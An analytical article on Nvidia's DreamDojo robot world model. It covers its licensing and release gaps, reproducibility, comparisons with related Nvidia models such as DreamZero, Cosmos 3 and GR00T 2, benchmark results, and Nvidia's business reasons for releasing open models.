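Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence. Anyone may use, change and sell the code if they keep the copyright notices and include the licence.

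The weights have different terms, which Nvidia's model card links to. In 2025, the Nvidia Open Model License allowed commercial use and let people distribute modified models if they included the licence and credited Nvidia. The company claimed no ownership of what the models generate. But users lost their rights if they removed a safety guardrail without adding a similar one, or if they sued someone on the grounds that the model infringed a copyright or patent. The guardrail rule makes this licence more restrictive than Apache 2.0, which lets people change anything.

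In March, Gao and colleagues still aimed to publish the distillation and teleoperation code "this month". By May, they had removed that plan from the README without announcing either item, and the August version doesn't announce them either. They could have added the code quietly, but more likely they dropped or postponed the plan. *DreamAvoid* used a distilled DreamDojo anyway, so a skilled team can get a fast model without the official code.

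The DreamDojo release lacks the distillation code, and its README lists post-training data for only one of the robots. Jim Fan therefore slightly overstated what is available when he said, according to The Decoder, that all weights, code, the post-training dataset, the evaluation set and the paper are open.

The README also lists the 44,000 hours of video as one of the project's main contributions, which could suggest that people can download it. They could get the EgoDex part from Apple, but there is no sign that Nvidia ever released DreamDojo-HV under that name. In November, Docca wrote that Nvidia had trained a newer model partly on 100,000 hours of its "open source human egocentric data". That collection is more than twice as long as DreamDojo-HV and may contain some of the same footage, but Docca doesn't connect the two.

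### What outsiders can reproduce

The code is open source, but the model is better described as open-weight. The difference affects which of the paper's claims other people can check.

Outside researchers can run the released models on the evaluation sets and compare the scores with the published ones. They can also post-train Cosmos-Predict2.5 on the same GR-1 recordings to repeat the main comparison between a model trained with human video and one trained without it. They could save DreamDojo at intervals during post-training to measure how much it forgets. Wei and colleagues evidently had access to the latent action model too, so outsiders can use it to label human video of their own.

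Without the missing footage, researchers can't run the most useful experiment, comparing pretraining on all 44,000 hours with pretraining on a fraction of them. The nearest substitute is to pretrain on EgoDex alone for the full 140,000 steps and compare the result with Nvidia's released model. If EgoDex's 829 hours did nearly as well, that would be strong evidence that most of DreamDojo-HV is unnecessary. By the earlier estimate, pretraining the 2B model this way would take about a day on 256 H100 chips, which is expensive for a university but possible.

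Outsiders also can't recheck the 0.995 correlation from the fruit-packing test, because the README doesn't list the robot, policy checkpoints or recordings they would need. The later tests by other groups used different robots and policies, so they don't show whether the original figure was right.

### Five models with different jobs

Nvidia's robotics models have similar names and often share training data, but they do different things. Let $o$ be the current camera image, $g$ a text instruction, $a$ the robot's next commands and $o'$ the video that follows:

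| Model | What it receives | What it generates | In symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | Image and text | Video | $p(o'\mid o,g)$ |
| DreamDojo | Image and commands | Video | $p(o'\mid o,a)$ |
| GR00T N1 | Image and instruction | Commands | $p(a\mid o,g)$ |
| EgoScale | Image and instruction | Commands for arms and hands | $p(a\mid o,g)$ |
| DreamZero | Image and instruction | Video and commands | $p(o',a\mid o,g)$ |

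GR00T is Nvidia's family of robot policies. *GR00T N1* (2025) describes the first one, a vision-language-action model (VLA) in which a vision-language model interprets the image and the instruction, and a diffusion network generates the movements. Nvidia trained the two parts together on robot recordings, human videos and synthetic data, and ran the policy on the GR-1 humanoid. DreamDojo can test a policy like this but can't replace it, because DreamDojo doesn't choose actions. The fruit-packing experiment, for example, tested a variant of GR00T N1.5.

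EgoScale trains a policy, rather than a simulator, on human video. According to Sugi's summary of Fan's April talk, the policy was pretrained on 21,000 hours of human video, then trained on 50 hours of motion capture and 4 hours of teleoperation. It controls hands with 22 movable joints, and it learned a new way to fold a shirt from one demonstration. Sugi puts motion capture and teleoperation together at less than 0.1 percent of the data, but by the hours given, they make up about 0.26 percent. Teleoperation alone makes up about 0.02 percent.

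Fan's main claim for EgoScale is a scaling law, in which the error on held-back data falls in a straight line as the logarithm of the pretraining hours rises:

$$L(h)\approx\alpha-\beta\log h$$

Here $h$ is the number of hours, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results. Each doubling of the data reduces the error by the same amount, so going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. This is encouraging for human video in general, but EgoScale outputs actions, while DreamDojo has to predict what happens to the cup. Gao and colleagues published no such curve for DreamDojo, and their comparison of data mixtures, in which the largest collection added very little, gives no reason to assume that it follows the same law.

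### World action models

Nvidia calls DreamZero a world action model. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduced it in the same month as DreamDojo. Sixteen of DreamDojo's 30 authors, including all three project leads, are also authors on the DreamZero paper.

The rules of probability show why a video generator is a natural starting point for such a policy:

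$$p(o',a\mid o,g)=p(o'\mid o,g)\;p(a\mid o,o',g)$$

The first factor is an ordinary video generator, which predicts what carrying out the instruction would look like. The second, called inverse dynamics, gives the commands that would produce that video. If the instruction is to pick up a pear and the model predicts a hand closing around it from the left, only a narrow range of arm movements fits. DreamZero generates the video and the commands together rather than in two steps, but they still have to match. According to Fan, the action fails if the video is hallucinated.

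Success bias therefore does less harm in a world action model than in DreamDojo. A world action model is a policy, and the video it predicts is its plan, so the video should show the pear ending up in the hand. It could be a decent policy even if it nearly always predicts success. The same bias could make DreamDojo a bad simulator, because it has to show a miss when the commands it receives would miss the pear.

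Ye and colleagues argue that VLAs handle new words and concepts well but struggle with unfamiliar physical motions in new places. Fan, who has called for a moment of silence for VLAs, agrees. According to Sugi, he said they are good at "knowledge and nouns, but not so much at physics and verbs", because most of their parameters serve language. He gave the example of an early VLA that moved a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift. The robot had to recognize someone who did not appear in its robot data, but the movement was simple. DreamZero, by contrast, untied a shoelace without training on that task.

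### Have VLAs lost?

The technical report for Nvidia's next video model, *Cosmos 3* (2026), includes some of the best evidence on this. Nvidia turned the smaller version of Cosmos 3 into a world action model by training it on DROID's robot recordings, then compared it with other policies on RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated tasks. Nvidia also entered it in RoboArena, where people with the same kind of robot run two policies side by side, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one.

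| Policy | Type | RoboLab success, specific instructions | RoboArena score, 30 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 policy | World action model | 39.7% | 1870 |
| π0.5 | VLA | 28.1% | 1555 |
| DreamZero | World action model | 23.9% | 1732 |
| GR00T N1.6 | VLA | 5.3% | – |

DreamZero is clearly ahead of π0.5 on real robots, based on hundreds of comparisons. In simulation it is slightly behind, by about the margin of error. (The text of the report gives DreamZero 25.2 percent, which would make the gap even smaller.) Simulated scenes may put a policy that starts from real video at a disadvantage, or the people judging RoboArena may value something that a success rate doesn't measure.

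The Cosmos 3 policy ranks first on both tests, but its RoboArena score came from only 20 comparisons and has a standard deviation of 122 points. Its 85-point lead over the runner-up, a policy called Spirit v1.6, could easily be luck.

Another RoboLab result is a bigger problem for Fan's argument. A version of the Cosmos 3 policy that skipped an intermediate stage of training on many kinds of action data scored 30.2 percent, hardly more than π0.5. The big improvement came from the action data. Cosmos 3 also contains a full vision-language component, so it combines the two approaches more than it replaces one with the other.

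On this evidence, VLAs are not obsolete, but world action models have quickly caught up with the best of them. Nvidia has acted on Fan's view. GamesBeat's *Nvidia and robotics leaders take physical AI to the real world* reports that chief executive Jensen Huang previewed GR00T N2, a planned world action model based on DreamZero, at the company's GTC conference in March. Nvidia was still offering customers GR00T N1.7 at the time.

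### Cosmos 3

According to the model card for *Cosmos 3* (2026), Nvidia published the weights on 31 May and the technical report in June. Cosmos 3 handles text, images, video, sound and actions in one network. One set of weights processes language and interprets images, another removes noise from video, sound and actions, and the two exchange information through attention.

Cosmos 3 can do three of the tasks described by the earlier equations, depending on which parts of the input are noise. If the actions are known and the video is noise, it predicts the video, as DreamDojo does. If the video is known and the actions are noise, it infers the actions. If both are noise, it acts as a policy. One model can therefore propose a movement and simulate its result, though developers usually train it further for one of these uses.

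It also represents human actions differently from DreamDojo. Instead of latent actions, it uses measured or estimated movements of the person's head and wrists, plus the positions of the fingertips. For a robot, it uses movements of the camera and grippers, and how far each gripper is open. Raising a hand by a centimetre gives similar numbers for a person and a robot. Head movement is recorded separately, which avoids the mixing of camera and hand motion that other researchers found in latent actions. But this method works only on footage with good tracking, and a gripper's position doesn't determine where the elbow is.

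*Cosmos 3* adds evidence for DreamDojo's basic idea that human video helps a model simulate robots. In one experiment, the researchers trained a copy of the model on first-person human video before adapting it to the AgiBot robot. Its PSNR on AgiBot video was 0.94 dB higher after 5,000 steps than that of a copy trained without the human video, and about 1.3 to 1.6 dB higher later. Those gains are two to three times as large as DreamDojo's. However, the copy with human video also had more training in total and had already learned to use actions as input, so other footage with action labels might have produced some of the same gain. When the researchers mixed the human and robot data, the gain was only 0.13 dB.

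Cosmos 3 doesn't start from DreamDojo's weights, and the Cosmos 3 report mentions DreamDojo only in lists of related work. At least 11 of DreamDojo's authors contributed to Cosmos 3, so Nvidia had the staff and model files to compare the two directly. For robot simulation, the report instead compares Cosmos 3 with Ctrl-World, a reasonable choice because both models trained on DROID. In that comparison, Ctrl-World scored 22.99 dB, and the two sizes of Cosmos 3 scored 25.52 and 26.04 dB.

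Other researchers have since compared the newer model with DreamDojo, and it has no clear lead. It roughly tied with DreamDojo-2B on WorldOracle's AgiBot recordings, and after ordinary training it did worse than DreamDojo in *Learning What Actions Change*.

### The interactive simulators

The models that Nvidia announced on 5 November come closer to replacing DreamDojo. Sim-Bimanual, which takes 59 joint values at each step, serves the same purpose as DreamDojo for two-armed robots. According to O'Shei, Nvidia also trained the fast versions on their own earlier output, as Gao and colleagues did. Qianli Ma and Chen-Hsuan Lin co-wrote both Nvidia's announcement and the DreamDojo paper.

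These similarities suggest, but don't prove, that Nvidia reused what it learned from DreamDojo. Self Forcing was already a public method, and the new models start from Cosmos 3. Sim-Bimanual also seems to replace DreamDojo, but that is an inference from what it does.

A change in Cosmos 3 may help explain how such a large model can run so fast. Its tokenizer and patching together reduce height and width by a factor of 32, compared with 16 in DreamDojo, so a frame of 640 by 480 pixels becomes 300 patches instead of 1,200. If Sim-Bimanual keeps this design, its slightly smaller frames need only 220 patches. But each patch covers four times the area, which may make small contacts even harder to represent.

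The new models also have simpler terms. Like Cosmos 3, they use OpenMDW, a permissive Linux Foundation licence that can cover weights, code and data together. O'Shei says developers can train the models further for their own sensors and camera positions. He adds that the real test is whether policies trained on the generated video work on physical robots, which is also the main gap in the evidence for DreamDojo.

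### GR00T 2

Four days later, Nvidia introduced GR00T 2, a world action model built on Cosmos. Nvidia's *What Is a World Action Model?* describes it as based on DreamZero, in much the same terms the company used for GR00T N2 in March. GR00T 2 is probably the same project as GR00T N2 with a shorter name.

Docca reports that GR00T 2 achieved an average success rate of 71 percent across 50 tasks after one demonstration of each, and 95 percent after five. Those results are impressive if the tasks were varied and difficult. With no demonstrations of the tasks, it completed 40 of the 50 at least once. This is harder to interpret because Docca doesn't give the number of attempts. With ten attempts per task, a policy that succeeds 15 percent of the time would, on average, complete about 40 tasks at least once.

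According to Docca, GR00T 2 ranks in the top three on four benchmarks that include both VLAs and world action models, and leads some of them. Foxconn is using it in server manufacturing, and Siemens is evaluating it. Nvidia acknowledges in its explainer that world action models still need further training for each new robot, and that transfer between robots with very different bodies is an open problem.

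Nvidia describes links between DreamDojo and GR00T 2 through DreamZero and Cosmos, but any direct contribution is undocumented. MicroAGI's cable-swapping policy is a version of GR00T 2, but it practised in a physics engine rather than in a learned simulator like the one Fan had proposed in April. In June, Nvidia wrote that its GEAR team, which made DreamDojo, was using Cosmos 3 to develop models that generate video and actions. The team seems to have shifted to developing policies and left general-purpose simulators to the Cosmos project.

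In the summary of new open models in its 1 December announcement, Nvidia lists GR00T 2 as the robotics entry and doesn't mention DreamDojo. People can still download DreamDojo, and researchers were still publishing tests of it in November, but it now looks more like a research project whose ideas carried over than a product Nvidia intends to maintain.

### Why a chip company gives models away

Nvidia earns most of its money from chips and the systems around them, so free models can pay for themselves if they lead people to buy more computing. Nvidia's own explanation is that every robotics team has to adapt a model to its own machines and tasks, which is practical only if the team has the weights. In its December announcement, Nvidia also gave a political reason, that open models advance American leadership in technology.

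Both reasons are plausible, and DreamDojo is a good example of the first. It can't simulate a new robot without further training, so a closed version would be of little use to a company with an unusual robot arm.

By the earlier estimates, Gao and colleagues' standard post-training takes about 1,150 chip-hours for the 2B model and 6,100 to 9,200 for the 14B model. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $2,300 for the small model and $12,000 to $18,000 for the large one, not including policy evaluation. The Apache licence doesn't require Nvidia's hardware, but that hardware is the easiest choice because Gao and colleagues developed and timed DreamDojo on it.

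Independent reporting shows some more direct links between open models and sales. The Decoder reported that Nvidia announced a large driving model at its Taipei event and said carmakers should use it to train smaller models, which would run in the car on Nvidia's Drive AGX Thor chip. The Robot Report's *NVIDIA launches GR00T 2 and Isaac Lab 3.0 at CoRL* (2026) lists the South Korean startup RLWRLD among both the users of Nvidia's robotics software and the companies in which Nvidia plans to invest. Nvidia therefore stands to gain from some of its users' success as well as from their spending on chips.

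VentureBeat connected DreamDojo's release to Nvidia's ambitions in robotics and to growing spending on AI infrastructure. The blog AnIntent goes further and says that chip sales follow when companies train Nvidia's models for their own use. That is the blogger's interpretation of a remark by Nvidia's Ming-Yu Liu, who co-authored DreamDojo. Liu told Axios that openness lets hardware makers customize the models and helps later versions meet the industry's needs.

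Nobody has published figures on how many chips Nvidia sells because of its open models. The company does report downloads, and its *10M Downloads and Counting* gives a total of 10 million for Cosmos. But one developer can download a model many times, and many people who try a model never buy anything for it.

The commercial explanation fits Nvidia's willingness to help possible rivals. Alibaba's RynnWorld-Latent, which scored higher than DreamDojo on three of its own test sets, uses Nvidia's Cosmos3-Edge as its video generator. A chip company can benefit whichever model people prefer, so it has less reason to avoid supplying a competitor than a company that depends on selling robot models.

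Nvidia also has a financial interest in its claims about simulation. If Fan's slogan that compute equals environment equals data is true, a shortage of robot recordings would increase demand for the chips Nvidia sells. The slogan could still be true, but Nvidia's interest is a good reason to give more weight to tests on real robots by people outside the company.
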